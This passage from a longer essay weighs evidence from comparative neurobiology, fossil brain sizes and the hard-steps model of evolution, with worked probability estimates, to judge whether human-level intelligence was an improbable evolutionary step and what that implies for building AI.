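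Comb jellies may have branched off from all other animals before sponges did. If so, neurons either arose twice, or they arose once and the ancestors of sponges and placozoans lost them. A single origin is easier to believe if sponges branched off first, but *Independent origins of neurons and synapses* (Moroz and Kohn, 2016) notes that either branching order is compatible with one origin or two.

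Biologists have argued about the animal family tree since 2008, when a comparison of genes from 77 organisms unexpectedly placed comb jellies on the first branch. The evidence is faint because the first two branchings may have happened within five million years of each other, about 600 million years ago or more. Scientific American's *What were the first animals?* (2026) describes an approach, published in 2023, that compares where genes sit on chromosomes. Comb jellies and single-celled relatives of animals share some gene arrangements that sponges, jellyfish and animals like us lack. This suggests that the other animals inherited rearrangements that happened after comb jellies branched off.

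Copley (2025), in *Sponges, ctenophores, and the statistical significance of syntenies*, argues that the 2023 study overstated its case. To estimate how often genes would end up together by chance, its researchers shuffled each species' genes independently, even though related species inherit similar arrangements. Copley demonstrated the problem by adding a copy of a sea anemone's gene positions as a new species. The copy contained no new information, but shuffling all the species then made large groups of linked genes look much less likely to arise by chance. With a better test he still found some of the linked groups, but not enough to support all the rearrangements on which the 2023 argument relied.

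The case for sponges has also weakened. In November 2025 Jacob Steenwyk and Nicole King published an analysis in *Science* that favoured sponges, but the journal retracted it three months later at their request. Thorp (2026), in *Retraction of Research Article*, explains that unequal numbers of sponges and comb jellies had biased one of the scores, and that the software could not properly handle one step. Casey Dunn, who found the errors with colleagues, told Scientific American that the corrected data strongly support comb jellies. *Toward a genomic understanding of the tree of life* (2026) reports no sign that the dispute is ending.

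Burkhardt, Colgren and colleagues (2023), in *Syncytial nerve net in a ctenophore*, used electron microscopes to reconstruct part of the nerve net of a young comb jelly. The five nerve-net neurons in their sample shared a single continuous membrane, with no synapses between them, so they formed one large cell with several nuclei. To check this, the researchers put a dye that spreads through membranes into one cell of a two-cell embryo. The dye stained only half of the later body, but it reached nerve-net cells throughout the animal. Synapses do connect the net to the cells that sense touch and to those that move the cilia.

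*Syncytial nets vs. chemical signaling* treats this net as further evidence of a separate origin, along with the unusual structure of comb jelly synapses and the lack of many signalling chemicals that other animals use. But it suggests that the fused net is probably a later specialisation, since a few other animals have fused neurons too. By contrast, Jékely, Paps and Nielsen (2015), in *The phylogenetic position of ctenophores and the origin(s) of nervous systems*, point to features that comb jellies share with other animals, including signalling with small proteins and some of the molecules that release chemicals at synapses. These features are consistent with a common ancestor that had neurons, but two lineages could also have evolved neurons separately from the same older proteins. Burkhardt and colleagues leave the number of origins open, and so does *Molecular and electrophysiological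 properties underlying calcium signaling in muscle cells of ctenophores* (2026).

Suppose, for illustration, that on planets with observers, neurons evolve outside the observers' own lineage an average of once if they are easy to evolve and 0.01 times if they are hard. At least one such extra origin would then occur on 63% of these planets in the easy case and 1% in the hard case. Proof that comb jellies evolved neurons separately would therefore favour the easy case by a factor of about 60. But if the biological evidence favours two origins by only four to one, it favours the easy case by less than three to one. Proof of a single origin would favour the hard case by about the same amount, or by less if the first animals with neurons occupied the niche and kept other lineages from evolving them.

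If comb jellies evolved their own kind of neuron, that would suggest neurons evolve easily, but perhaps only some kinds can be extended into large brains, as in Shulman and Bostrom's example of a try-once step. None of the comb jellies' descendants evolved a large brain. This is only weak evidence that their kind of neuron can't be extended, though, because jellyfish have had our kind for just as long and are no cleverer.

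### Brains, and what replaces a cortex

A brain brings neurons together, so signals from the eyes, nose and skin can combine and the results can pass to further layers of cells. According to *Unraveling mechanisms of human brain evolution* (2024), this arrangement makes higher-order processing possible. *Non-visual photoreceptive brain specification in sea urchin larvae* (2025) reports that biologists still disagree about whether the brains of insects, octopuses and vertebrates descend from one ancestral brain. The nerve cords of some worms and of vertebrates develop with the same genes active in the same order. This could mean that their common ancestor had such a cord, or that several lineages evolved one separately using the same genes.

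Gathering neurons together was probably not a hard step in either case. Jokura and Jékely describe a group of small, simple worms in which nerve cords seem to have formed several times, while some members returned to a more scattered net. Box jellyfish have four clusters of neurons and eyes, linked by a nerve ring, and each cluster includes two eyes with lenses. Even *Hydra*, a tiny freshwater polyp with one of the most diffuse nerve nets, has a ring of neurons around its mouth.

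In most of the cortex, the folded outer layer of the human brain, neurons lie in six layers, and similar circuits handle sight, touch and planning. Birds do not have a six-layered cortex. The corresponding part of their brain consists largely of clusters of neurons, and crows use it to solve problems that many mammals cannot. Octopuses are also clever, and they have neither structure. So the six-layered cortex may be a good way to build a clever animal, but it is not the only one.

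### Open-ended learning

Animals need more than a place where signals meet, because much of what matters to them changes within a lifetime. In classical conditioning, an animal learns that one event predicts another, such as a buzzer before food. In operant conditioning, it learns that an action brings a reward. Many simple animals can do some of this. The biologists Simona Ginsburg and Eva Jablonka argue that a few lineages went much further and evolved *unlimited associative learning*, in which the number of possible associations is practically endless. Birch, Ginsburg and Jablonka (2020), in *Unlimited Associative Learning and the origins of consciousness*, define it by five abilities. AI researchers have methods that do something similar to each:

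| Ability | Example | A comparable method in machines |
|---|---|---|
| Learning about combinations of features | Avoiding things that are striped and buzz, but not things that only buzz | Networks with several layers |
| Learning about things with no built-in meaning | An unfamiliar pattern comes to signal food | Networks that start with random weights |
| Chaining associations | A tone predicts a light that predicts food | Temporal-difference learning |
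| Bridging a gap in time | A flash of light ends before the food arrives | Networks that store earlier inputs |
| Changing values quickly | A food loses its appeal once it has made the animal ill | Planning with a model of what each action leads to |

Temporal-difference learning shows how a machine can chain associations. The program keeps an estimate of how much reward each situation will lead to, and corrects it after every step:

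new estimate = old estimate + a × (reward + estimate for the next situation − old estimate)

Here a sets the speed of learning. Suppose a is 0.5, a light comes before food worth 1, and nothing of value follows the food. The estimate for the light rises from 0 to 0.5 after one trial and 0.75 after two. If a tone then comes before the light, the estimate for the tone rises to 0.38, even though food has never followed the tone. In mammals, some dopamine-releasing neurons fire in a pattern much like the bracketed error.

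The formula does not cover the last row of the table. If the food goes bad, the estimate for the tone stays high until the program goes through the sequence again. A program that also learns what follows the tone can work out the new value immediately.

Birch and colleagues think that most vertebrates have all five abilities, as do octopuses, squid, cuttlefish and some arthropods, including honeybees and fruit flies. They suspect that sea slugs, roundworms, and earthworms and their relatives do not. Biologists have mostly tested the abilities one at a time, so bees, for example, might use separate and more limited mechanisms for sight and smell. If the list is right, open-ended learning probably arose three times.

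Ginsburg and Jablonka make the larger claim that this kind of learning marks the origin of consciousness. Jablonka and Ginsburg (2025), in *Consciousness*, connect it to a brain in which units for sensing, acting, remembering and evaluating all exchange signals with a central hub. The evidence about how often such learning evolved does not depend on the claim about consciousness. It also does not follow that a machine would need either, since Birch and colleagues allow that people might build machines that learn this way with few of the features they associate with conscious animals.

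### A limit from clever animals

The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses, which was also an ancestor of earthworms, lived at least 560 million years ago. Shulman and Bostrom describe it as a tiny wormlike creature with an extremely primitive nervous system. Octopuses now have more nervous tissue for their body size than fish or reptiles. Our last common ancestor with crows lived about 300 million years ago, and with elephants about 100 million years ago. Complex learning and tool use evolved in these lineages separately from ours.

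There was therefore probably no hard step between the wormlike ancestor and an animal as clever as a crow. Suppose open-ended learning was so hard to evolve from that ancestor that it arose, on average, only 0.01 more times per planet outside the observers' own line. Then about one planet in 20,000 would have two or more of these further origins. If the average were one, about 26% of planets would.

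This reasoning does not rule out Shulman's suggestion that the ancestor's brain happened to be unusually easy to extend. The lucky feature might have been an arrangement of its few neurons or a rule for changing synapses. Such a feature would have made intelligence possible but not inevitable, since most of the ancestor's descendants never grew large brains.

This kind of luck would be less of a problem for an engineer than luck on the way from apes to humans because, as Shulman remarks, animal nervous systems are easier to study and dissect. Anything essential that octopuses and humans inherited from their common ancestor should exist in both, and perhaps in flies and worms, whose brains are small enough to map. Researchers could look for it among the features these animals share. They might still overlook it, since a feature can be present in every animal they study without anyone knowing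 what it does.

The limit also does not apply to intelligence above a crow's. Shulman and Bostrom compare animal brains with chess programs, which beat every human player but use methods that do not readily carry over to other tasks. A crow's way of solving problems might similarly stop improving, however large its brain became. In that case, the fact that crow-level intelligence evolved easily would be weak evidence of how easily human-level intelligence evolves. Octopuses and crows learn about many kinds of things, so the comparison with chess probably understates their generality. But only a separate lineage that reached our level could rule out such a plateau, and no known lineage has done so.

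### What machines already do

Machines may fall short of animals because real neurons do more than the simplified model. Shulman and Bostrom give rough figures for the computing power needed to simulate one neuron in real time. Multiplying these by the 10^11 neurons of a human brain gives:

| Model of a neuron | Operations per second, one neuron | Operations per second, human brain |
|---|---|---|
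| Very simple | 1,000 | 10^14 |
| Electrically realistic | 1.2 million | 10^17 |
| Realistic, with many separate compartments | 10^9 to 10^10 | 10^20 to 10^21 |

The fastest supercomputers now exceed 10^18 operations per second, so the first two are within reach and the third is not. If thinking depends on the finest details of neurons, human-level AI needs far more hardware or a different way of doing the same work. That would make AI more expensive without making workable algorithms rare. They might be rare, however, if neurons contain some mechanism that the models omit. Shulman and Bostrom consider this somewhat more plausible than a comparable problem in geology or astronomy, though they note that models of single neurons have predicted the neurons' behaviour impressively well. Networks of the simplest units can already recognise objects and write programs, so at least those abilities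 do not depend on such a mechanism.

An ordinary graphics card has enough computing power to simulate a fly's 100,000 neurons, which would need about 10^11 operations per second even with the electrically realistic model. Neuroscientists published a wiring diagram of an entire adult fruit fly brain in 2024. But a diagram of synapses leaves out much of what a simulation needs, such as how each synapse changes with experience and the chemicals that spread between cells without synapses. Jokura and Jékely report that researchers traced all 20 neurons of the inner nerve net in one small *Hydra* and found no synapses.

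Engineers have mostly not tried to copy one. They train artificial networks by a method that brains probably do not use in the same form. A network with a million weights makes an error, and the designer needs to know which weights to blame, a difficulty known as credit assignment. Changing each weight in turn to see what happens would take a million runs. Backpropagation instead works backwards from the error through the layers and calculates the effect of every weight at a cost of only a few runs. Each weight then moves a little in the direction that reduces the error:

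new weight = old weight − a × (change in error per unit change in the weight)

It is not obvious how a synapse in a brain could use this calculation, because error signals would have to travel back through connections of matching strength. Neuroscientists disagree about how brains solve the problem. This matters less for AI than it might seem, because a solution exists whether or not evolution found the same one.

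A honeybee can learn in a few trials that a scent means sugar, while an artificial neural network that starts with random weights may need thousands of examples. Part of the difference comes from the bee's inherited biases, which evolved over many generations. A network already trained on a large body of data can also learn a new task from a few examples, so the fair comparison is between a bee and a pretrained network.

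The other advantage is that animals learn throughout their lives. When a network trains on a new task, it often overwrites weights that an older task depends on. Developers can mix old examples with new ones, but this takes a lot of computation, and the weights of a large model usually stay fixed while people use it. Even *Hydra* keeps the timing of its movements as its nerve net gains and loses neurons. Both advantages are unlikely to come from an algorithm that rarely evolves. Insects, octopuses and vertebrates all learn quickly and go on learning, and if they evolved these abilities separately, evolving them did not take extraordinary luck. A rule for changing synapses that they all inherited would again be the exception.

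### Moravec's paradox

In the 1980s Moravec and other roboticists noticed that computers did well at tasks that people find difficult, such as proving theorems and playing board games, but badly at seeing, walking and picking things up, which small children learn without lessons. This became known as Moravec's paradox. Moravec argued that natural selection had refined perception and movement over hundreds of millions of years, but had had very little time to refine abstract reasoning. People find the older skills easy because most of the processing is unconscious.

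Evolution may refine a skill over a long time without that skill being a hard step. Skilled movement has evolved too often, and in brains too small, to depend on a rare algorithm. By Shulman and Bostrom's figures, a fruit fly has about 100,000 neurons, an ant 250,000 and a honeybee just under a million, yet these insects can walk over rough ground, find their way home or land on a moving flower. Birds and bats evolved flight separately from insects, and octopuses handle objects with arms that have no bones.

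Engineers have trouble with perception and movement for more ordinary reasons. A robot needs motors and sensors that withstand wear, and its mistakes can break things. A chess program can play millions of games against itself in a day, while a robot arm in a real kitchen can only practice in real time. Simulations help, but they reproduce friction and soft materials imperfectly. People have also written down much of their reasoning, but there is no comparable record of what their fingers felt while they tied a knot. Driverless taxis now carry passengers in several cities, so engineers can automate perception and movement where they can collect enough data and the task does not require hands.

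Moravec's paradox is mainly a reason for caution about premise 3 of the evolutionary argument, which assumes that what was non-hard for evolution is not extremely difficult for engineers. Moravec's explanation also suggests that the abilities that distinguish humans from other apes should be among the easier ones to engineer, because evolution had only about six million years to refine them. But these abilities may have needed little refinement because they depended on a single improbable change, which could be hard to find even though it happened recently.

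## Whether human intelligence came too quickly to have been a hard step

Our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees about six million years ago, and every difference between the two species has evolved since then. Six million years is about a thousandth of the habitable window. A cautious reading is that this leaves time for at most one hard step, while a bolder reading is that it leaves time for none, so human-level thinking must be easy to evolve from something like an ape. Shulman points out that if the hard steps all came early, human-level AI might follow AI at the level of a mouse or a chimpanzee with little warning.

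Shulman and Bostrom support the cautious reading, which follows from the spacing of hard steps. If there were five hard steps, each permanent once completed, the chance of a second one since the split is the 0.5% calculated earlier, and the chance of a third as well is about one in 90,000. The total makes little difference, since even with twelve hard steps the chance of a second is only 1.5%.

The argument that human intelligence came too quickly to have been a hard step assumes that the wait for it began when our lineage split from that of chimpanzees, six million years ago. On that assumption, the hard-steps model seems to support the argument, because planets that complete five hard steps wait about 900 million years for each one.

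### When the waiting began

The wait for a hard step starts at its precursor stage, the level of brain and behaviour from which the step first becomes possible. The date of our split from our closest living relatives depends instead on which relatives happened to survive. If chimpanzees and bonobos had died out, our closest living relatives would be gorillas, and the split would be a few million years older. If all the other great apes had died out, it would be more than 14 million years old, going by Shulman's dates for the great-ape family. None of these extinctions would have changed how long our ancestors took to make the step.

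Any step that humans took and chimpanzees did not must have happened after the two lineages split, however long the wait before it. On the scale of Hanson's locks, where the whole window lasts an hour, the six million years since the split are about four seconds. A film of the last four seconds of a successful attempt would show the fifth and last lock opening, whether the person had worked on it for five seconds or fifteen minutes. It would very rarely show two locks opening, so the cautious reading still holds.

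Suppose the human step was hard and was the last one needed. On successful planets it is then equally likely to happen at any moment between the start of the precursor stage and the end of the window. With 1,000 million years still to come, the chance that it happens within d million years of the precursor stage is:

chance = d ÷ (d + 1,000)

| Start of the wait | What appeared or lived then | Chance that a hard step comes this soon |
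|---|---|---|
| 6 Myr ago | Last common ancestor with chimpanzees | 0.6% |
| 20 Myr ago | Early apes | 2% |
| 100 Myr ago | Last common ancestor with elephants | 9% |
| 500 Myr ago | Early vertebrates | 33% |
| 1,200 Myr ago | Sex | 55% |

The last row corresponds to the model of Snyder-Beattie and colleagues, which has no step between sex and human intelligence. Humans arrived at an ordinary time for a hard step if we count from the origin of sex, but surprisingly early if we count from an ape six million years ago. So the argument that human intelligence came too quickly to be a hard step depends on the date of the precursor stage, which the split from chimpanzees does not establish.

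### The wait and the change

The rapid growth of the human brain does not show that the step was easy, because the growth may have followed a long wait. According to a letter to Inference (2021), the human brain tripled in size in the last few million years and is now three times as large as a chimpanzee's. That period covers only the growth itself. Before it started, apes might have spent one million years or fifteen million in a state from which it could have started at any time.

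The growth was not fast by the standards of natural selection either. To triple in three million years, or 120,000 generations, brain size has to increase by an average of about one part in 100,000 per generation. By the formula given earlier, a mutation with an advantage of 1% takes about 23,000 years to become common. Six million years is long enough for some 260 such mutations to spread one after another, and many can spread at the same time. Ordinary selection could therefore have produced most of the growth once something triggered it. Fossil skulls do not show whether that trigger was common or rare.

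One possibility is that the benefits of a larger brain began to outweigh the energy it uses. Brain tissue uses more than 20 times as much energy as the same amount of muscle, and the letter in *Inference* argues that most animals therefore have the smallest brain that still lets them find food, escape predators and compete for mates. *Continuing the takeoffs debate*, an essay on how suddenly AI might improve, gives a related explanation. Humans gained their advantage from designing technology, doing science and accumulating culture, which have little to do with the tasks chimpanzees face. Evolution had hardly been selecting for these abilities, so simple changes to a chimpanzee might improve them a great deal. What selection favours can also shift quickly as a species and its surroundings change.

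On this account, selection took a long time to start favouring better thinking, which then evolved without much difficulty. The shift in selection may have been improbable, since it happened in only one lineage of apes, but AI developers can skip it because they choose what to reward. The account is also compatible with a rare innovation in the brain. A new way of combining ideas may have first made culture and toolmaking advantageous, with selection for larger brains coming afterwards.

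### Comparing an easy step with a hard one

A short wait is evidence for an easy step only if that wait is more likely when the step is easy than when it is hard. To compare the two cases, we can count from 100 million years ago, around the time of our last common ancestor with dolphins. Suppose evolution needs N million years of steady progress from there before human-level intelligence is possible. If the human step is easy, it happens as soon as those N million years are over. If it is hard, it then has a small, constant chance of happening each year. Among planets where it happens before the window ends, a hard step is therefore equally likely to come at any time between N million years and the end of the window, 1,100 million years after the ancestor.

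N is unknown, but it cannot be more than 100 because people are already here. If every whole number from 1 to 100 is equally likely, the chances of reaching human level in the hundredth million years are:

if the step is easy: 1 ÷ 100

if the step is hard: the average of 1 ÷ (1,100 − N), or about 1 ÷ 1,050

The actual date is therefore about ten times as probable if the step was easy as if it was hard. Someone who began with even odds would then give a 9% probability that it was hard. If we count from 20 million years ago instead, the ratio is about 50 to 1 and the probability falls to 2%.

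These ratios assume that all values of N are equally likely, so a process is as likely to last 91 to 100 million years as 1 to 10 million. When nobody knows even roughly how long something takes, it is at least as reasonable to treat each factor of ten as equally likely, so that 1 to 10 million years is as probable as 10 to 100 million. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues did this for their waiting times. An easy step would then usually have come much sooner than 100 million years after the ancestor, so the actual date fits an easy step less well. The table compares the two assumptions, with one million years as the shortest time allowed under the second.

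| Clock starts | Odds for an easy step, every number of years equally likely | Odds for an easy step, every factor of ten equally likely |
|---|---|---|
| 6 Myr ago | 167 to 1 | 93 to 1 |
| 20 Myr ago | 50 to 1 | 17 to 1 |
| 100 Myr ago | 10 to 1 | 2.3 to 1 |
| 500 Myr ago | 2.5 to 1 | 1 to 2.2 |

If the clock starts 100 million years ago, the second assumption raises the final probability of a hard step from 9% to 30%. The odds also depend on the shortest time allowed, with a minimum of 10 million years giving 4.6 to 1 and a minimum of 10,000 years giving only 1.2 to 1. If the clock starts 500 million years ago, the second assumption even slightly favours a hard step, because an easy one would probably not have taken so long.

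The starting date matters more than either assumption about N. Our last common ancestor with dolphins was a small mammal, much less clever than a dolphin, and primates and dolphins evolved their large brains separately much later. If the question is how hard it is to get from a dolphin's level of intelligence to ours, 100 million years is too long, and a later starting date strengthens the case that the step was easy.

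### Counting species instead of years

Another version of the argument counts clever species, because it is hard to say when the first animal became as clever as a dolphin. Suppose that three lineages have become clever so far (primates, dolphins and one other) and that, at the same rate, 30 would do so before Earth becomes uninhabitable. If clever species almost never reach human level, then on the rare planet where one does, it is equally likely to be any of the 30, so the chance that it is the third is 3.3%. If one clever species in three reaches human level, the chance that the third is the first to do so is (2/3)² × 1/3, or 15%. This favours the one-in-three rate over the very low one by 4.4 to 1, and no other rate is favoured more strongly.

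The result barely changes if we define "clever" more loosely to include crows, parrots, elephants, whales, seals, tigers, some dogs, octopuses and a number of large ice-age mammals. With 30 clever species so far, we should expect about 300 in all. If one in 30 succeeds, the chance that the thirtieth is the first to do so is 1.2%, compared with 0.33% if success is extremely rare, so the odds are still 3.7 to 1.

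But under the looser definition, a step can be easy for a planet even if any one species is unlikely to make it. If one clever species in 30 succeeds, a planet that produces 300 is practically certain to produce a civilisation. This distinction bears on the common objection that our ancestors moved quickly only because they happened to have dexterous fingers, a rich social life and a suitable voice. Observers will always find that they descend from a species with everything it needed, however many others lacked something. The count is compatible with dozens of stuck species for each successful one, and is evidence only against success rates so low that most planets with clever animals never produce a civilisation.

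If a success rate of one in 30 applied to AI designs, it would be a nuisance for developers, but they could try 30 designs. Workable algorithms are far rarer than that in the Hard Intelligence scenario.

Both versions of the argument assume that clever species would keep appearing at least as often as they have so far. If such species become more common over time, a hard step is more likely to come late, so our early arrival is stronger evidence against a hard step. For example, if the number of clever lineages grows in proportion to the time since the first one appeared, the chance that a hard step comes in the first 100 million of 1,100 million years is 0.8%, compared with 9% if the number stays constant.

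Another species is unlikely to evolve human-level intelligence and so settle whether the step was hard, because humans may have pre-empted it. Shulman and Bostrom add that estimates of how often clever animals evolve such intelligence must allow for this, much as estimates of the risk of human extinction must allow for nobody being left to record it.

### A standard chosen in hindsight

A more serious objection to using dolphins as the standard of cleverness is that we chose them by looking at the most intelligent animals apart from ourselves. The inhabitants of any other planet would presumably do the same.

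Suppose that brains slowly improve in many lineages and that the step to human intelligence is hard. On a planet where that step came 800 million years later than on ours, other animals' brains would have kept improving in the meantime. The inhabitants would compare themselves with animals far cleverer than dolphins, and they too would find that those animals had reached their level only recently. If observers always appear about 20 million years after the next most intelligent animals reach their level, we should expect a 20-million-year wait whether the human step is hard or easy, and the odds of 50 to 1 would fall to 1 to 1.

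Older surveys of fossil skulls give this objection some support. They suggest that the brains of land vertebrates grew little relative to body size during the age of the dinosaurs, and began to grow markedly only after the asteroid impact 66 million years ago. If relative brain size has kept rising since then, the later observers evolved, the cleverer the next most intelligent species alive with them would have been.

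The objection would fail if we could justify a standard without looking at the runners-up. For example, biologists might show that the human step requires a certain kind of memory, and then work out when animals first had it. Convergent evolution does not supply such a standard by itself. Several lineages reached the level of a crow or a dolphin, so that level was probably not hard to reach, but this does not show that the human step was possible from there.

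We can also make the opposite mistake and choose a precursor so close to ourselves that the wait is bound to be short. Human-level intelligence evolved at most two or three million years after the earliest members of our genus appeared. At best, this shows that the last stage was easy. There could still have been a hard step between the first apes and those early humans.

The fossil skulls also suggest another way luck might have mattered. Perhaps dinosaurs, or other animals of their time, kept more intelligent competitors from evolving until the asteroid hit. The impact then had to be severe enough to wipe out the animals holding back larger brains, but mild enough to spare the ancestors of those that later evolved them. The intelligence of crows, elephants and people would all depend on the same accident, which would weaken the evidence from convergent evolution. Octopuses are harder to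 explain this way, because the impact may have affected sea life differently and soft bodies leave almost no record of brain size. This kind of luck would make intelligent life rarer without making AI harder to build, because building AI does not depend on such an impact.

### How much time large animals have left

The calculations so far assume that large animals had another billion years to evolve. Shulman and Bostrom consider this an upper bound, especially for large mammals, because some natural event might have ended these animals' evolution much sooner if humans had not evolved. If less time remained, the quick arrival of human intelligence would be less surprising for a hard step. With only 100 million years remaining, half of all successful planets would complete a hard step within 100 million years of its precursor stage, and the odds favoring an easy step would fall from 10:1 to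 1.4:1.

We do not know that the window is so short. If there is a 20% chance that large animals have 100 million years left and an 80% chance that they have the full billion, the odds for an easy step are about 4.5 to 1.

That figure is correct if the uncertainty is whether large animals have a short future on all Earth-like planets or on none. The odds rise to nearly 9 to 1 if instead one planet in five has a short window and the rest have long ones. A hard step succeeds mainly on planets that allow plenty of time for it, so few observers who depended on one would live on a planet with a short window.

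Many planets may even have longer windows than Earth. Shulman and Bostrom calculate that a star with 90% of the Sun's mass would last about 30% longer and shine about 70% as brightly. A planet orbiting at 0.83 times Earth's distance from the Sun would receive as much energy as Earth does, and for longer. By their figures, stars somewhat lighter than the Sun are also more common than stars like it. If such planets can support large animals for longer than ours can, a hard step would have more time to happen there, and a typical civilisation that depended on one would have taken longer to appear than ours did.

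### Steps with only one chance

A try-once step involves no waiting, so a short wait is not evidence against it. Such a step could be something that each clever lineage either gets right or gets wrong for good. A lineage that develops flippers instead of hands, for example, might have permanently failed it. In that case other lineages provide further chances, and the count of clever species accounts for failures at this step as it does for failures from any other cause.

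The count does not help if all the clever lineages depend on the same piece of luck, such as the easily extended brain architecture that Shulman thinks an early ancestor may have had. On most planets, clever species might then keep appearing for a billion years without any of them reaching human level. On the few planets with the right architecture, one of the first clever species would soon reach it. Observers would exist only on these few planets, and they would measure a wait as short as if the human step were easy everywhere.

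If humans inherited a lucky architecture from an early ancestor, our relatives, including chimpanzees, should have it too. A hard step taken since humans and chimpanzees split must be among the differences between the two species.

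## What changed in the brain between apes and humans

Biologists can look for differences between apes and humans in brains, genomes and fossil skulls. The human brain may be a larger version of the ape brain, or a change in its wiring or in how its neurons learn may have given our ancestors a new algorithm. Enlargement is unlikely to have been a hard step, because many lineages have evolved larger brains. A new algorithm could have been a hard step, in which case engineers might have to rediscover it to build AI.

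| Evidence | If the brain was only enlarged | If it also gained a new algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Anatomy | The cells and proportions of an ape brain of that size | Perhaps new kinds of cell or connection |
| Genes | Changes that produce more neurons | Changes in how neurons connect or learn |
| Fossils and tools | Abilities improve as brains grow | Abilities improve at some point without much growth |

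The last column is harder to test, because two computers with identical parts can run different programs. Both accounts may be true, since an algorithm might work only in a brain above a certain size, or a large brain might be worth the energy it uses only once the algorithm exists.

### Counting neurons

Herculano-Houzel (2009), in *The Human Brain in Numbers*, argues that the number of neurons is a better guide to an animal's cognitive ability than brain size, whether measured by weight or against the size expected for its body. Biologists long preferred the second measure because elephants and whales have larger brains than ours. Humans score higher on it than any other mammal, but capuchin monkeys score much higher than gorillas, even though gorillas do better in cognitive tests.

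Her laboratory counts neurons by breaking brain tissue down into a uniform suspension and counting the cells in samples. Brain mass turns out to follow a different power of the number of neurons, N, in different groups of mammals:

rodents: mass ∝ N^1.55

primates: mass ∝ N^1.06

A rodent brain with ten times as many neurons is about 35 times as heavy, because the neurons themselves get larger. A primate brain with ten times as many is only 11 times as heavy. A capuchin's brain weighs 52 grams and has 3.7 billion neurons, while a capybara's weighs 75 grams and has 1.6 billion. Herculano-Houzel worked out the primate rule without using human data, then compared its predictions with counts from human brains:

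| Neurons (billions) | Rodent brain of 1.5 kg, predicted | Primate brain of 1.5 kg, predicted | Human brain, counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole brain | 12 | 93 | 86 |
| Cortex | 2 | 25 | 16 |
| Cerebellum | 10 | 61 | 69 |

The human brain has slightly fewer neurons than expected for a primate brain of its size, and over a third fewer in the cortex. *Can a few non‐coding mutations make a human brain?* estimates 28 billion neurons for chimpanzees and 33 billion for gorillas, roughly a third of our total. Herculano-Houzel estimates that gorillas, in turn, have about three times as many neurons as baboons. Food may have kept other apes from evolving more neurons. *Brain scaling in mammalian evolution* suggests that our ancestors overcame a limit on the energy available for neurons, which would not be an obstacle for engineers building AI.

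The figure of 86 billion neurons comes from only four brains, all from men. Goriely (2025), in *Eighty-six billion and counting*, calculates that four brains only place the average between 73 and 99 billion. Roberto Lent's group used the same method on the brains of five elderly women and found an average of 67 billion. Lent (2025) still defends the usual figure in *Yes, the human brain has around 86 billion neurons*. The comparison with other primates holds with either figure. The women's brains weighed 1.29 kg on average, for which the primate rule predicts about 81 billion neurons. They too had fewer neurons than expected, but more than twice as many as a chimpanzee.

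It is less clear that the number of neurons explains what people can do. *The elephant brain in numbers* (Herculano-Houzel, Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues, 2014) reports 257 billion neurons in an African elephant, three times the human figure. Since 97.5% of them were in the cerebellum, perhaps only cortical neurons matter. But one count gave minke whales 12.8 billion cortical neurons, and *The uniqueness of the human brain* reports three studies in which people averaged 10.2, 16.5 and 21 billion. Within each study, some people had at least twice as many as others, so unless the counting methods are at fault, some people have fewer cortical neurons than a minke whale.

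Breaking up the tissue also destroys every connection in it, so these counts can't show whether the wiring changed. A new algorithm might not need an unusual number of cells, so the human total could fit the primate rule even if our brains used one. Suppose the chance of a total this close to the rule was 90% if our brains were only enlarged, and 60% if they also used a new algorithm. The counts would then favour enlargement alone by only 1.5 to 1.

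Evidence about the brain's proportions is mixed. *Stereological estimation of total cell numbers* gives figures from the early anatomist Korbinian Brodmann, who found that the prefrontal cortex, which is important for planning, makes up nearly 30% of the neocortex in humans and 17% in chimpanzees. Newer work described in Neuroscience News' *Total Number of Neurons, Not Enlarged Prefrontal Region* (2016) found no relative increase in the number of prefrontal neurons. Even if Brodmann was right, giving more space to an existing region is a smaller change than evolving a new mechanism.

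An increase in brain size alone might also produce a sudden improvement in ability. Neurons work in combination, so Herculano-Houzel expects ability to grow much faster than the number of neurons, and perhaps to jump when a brain reaches some critical size. Tripling the size of an ape's brain could then increase ability far more than tripling the size of a small monkey's.

### Fossil skulls

The earliest hominins (members of our lineage since the split from chimpanzees) had brains of about 350 ml, according to *Endocranial volumes and human evolution*. *Homo sapiens* reached an average of 1,499 ml late in the Old Stone Age, and most of the growth came in the second half of the time between them. *Evolutionary lags in the primate brain size/body size relationship revisited* finds that australopithecines still fitted a primate trend, and that the steep rise began with the genus *Homo* about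 2.5 million years ago.

*Hominin brain size increase has emerged from within-species encephalization* (Püschel, Nicholson and colleagues, 2024) used brain volumes from 285 fossils to test whether brains grew steadily within species or jumped when new species appeared. The fossils' ages, body weights and family relationships are uncertain, so the paper ran each analysis on 1,000 versions of the data and 1,000 family trees. It found that later members of a species tended to have larger brains than earlier ones. After accounting for body weight, it found no separate trend from one species to the next. Growth was faster in more recent species and fastest in Neanderthals. This pattern fits ordinary selection within populations, perhaps with larger brains and richer culture each making the other more useful.

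Gingerich (2022), in *Pattern and rate in the Plio-Pleistocene evolution of modern human brain size*, finds that brain growth was less steady. Brains grew from 2.0 to 1.5 million years ago and again from about 700,000 to 10,000 years ago. Each period of growth followed a long period of little change. But the typical change per generation, 0.15 standard deviations, is almost the same as what biologists measure in living populations.

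Hubbe and Harvati (2026), in *Evolutionary drivers of encephalization and facial reduction in the genus Homo*, doubt that steady selection for larger brains mattered much. They measured 87 fossil and recent skulls and compared six models of how the skulls changed. For the main change in the shape of the braincase in our own lineage, a random walk received 96% of the statistical support and steady directional selection 4%. For braincase size, a model of stasis fit best. However, each lineage contained only five or six groups of skulls, very few for detecting a trend, and when they treated all Neanderthals as one group, different models fit best. They also measured skull shape and size without correcting for body size, whereas Püschel and colleagues tracked brain volume relative to body mass.

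The earlier conclusion that ordinary selection could have produced the growth holds under all of these histories. *Evolving a Field* describes the selection needed to produce large human brains as strong but "not implausibly formidable".

A fossil skull would not show whether the brain inside it used a new algorithm, but one small-brained species suggests that organisation matters as well as volume. *Homo floresiensis*, which lived on an Indonesian island until about 50,000 years ago, had a brain of around 430 ml, no larger than an australopithecine's. Yet *Variation and convergence in the morpho-functional properties of the mammalian neocortex* credits it with sophisticated stone tools. Its ancestors may have had larger brains, and it may have kept some of their abilities as its brain shrank. But making stone tools is only a small part of what human thinking can do, so we can't infer from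 this species how small a brain could support the rest.

### Human-specific genes

Several genes that exist only in humans seem to increase the number of neurons. The best studied are the *NOTCH2NL* genes, which are partial copies of a much older gene, *NOTCH2*. In a growing brain, stem cells can divide to make more stem cells or turn into neurons. *NOTCH2NL* delays their turning into neurons, so stem cells build up first and can eventually produce more neurons.

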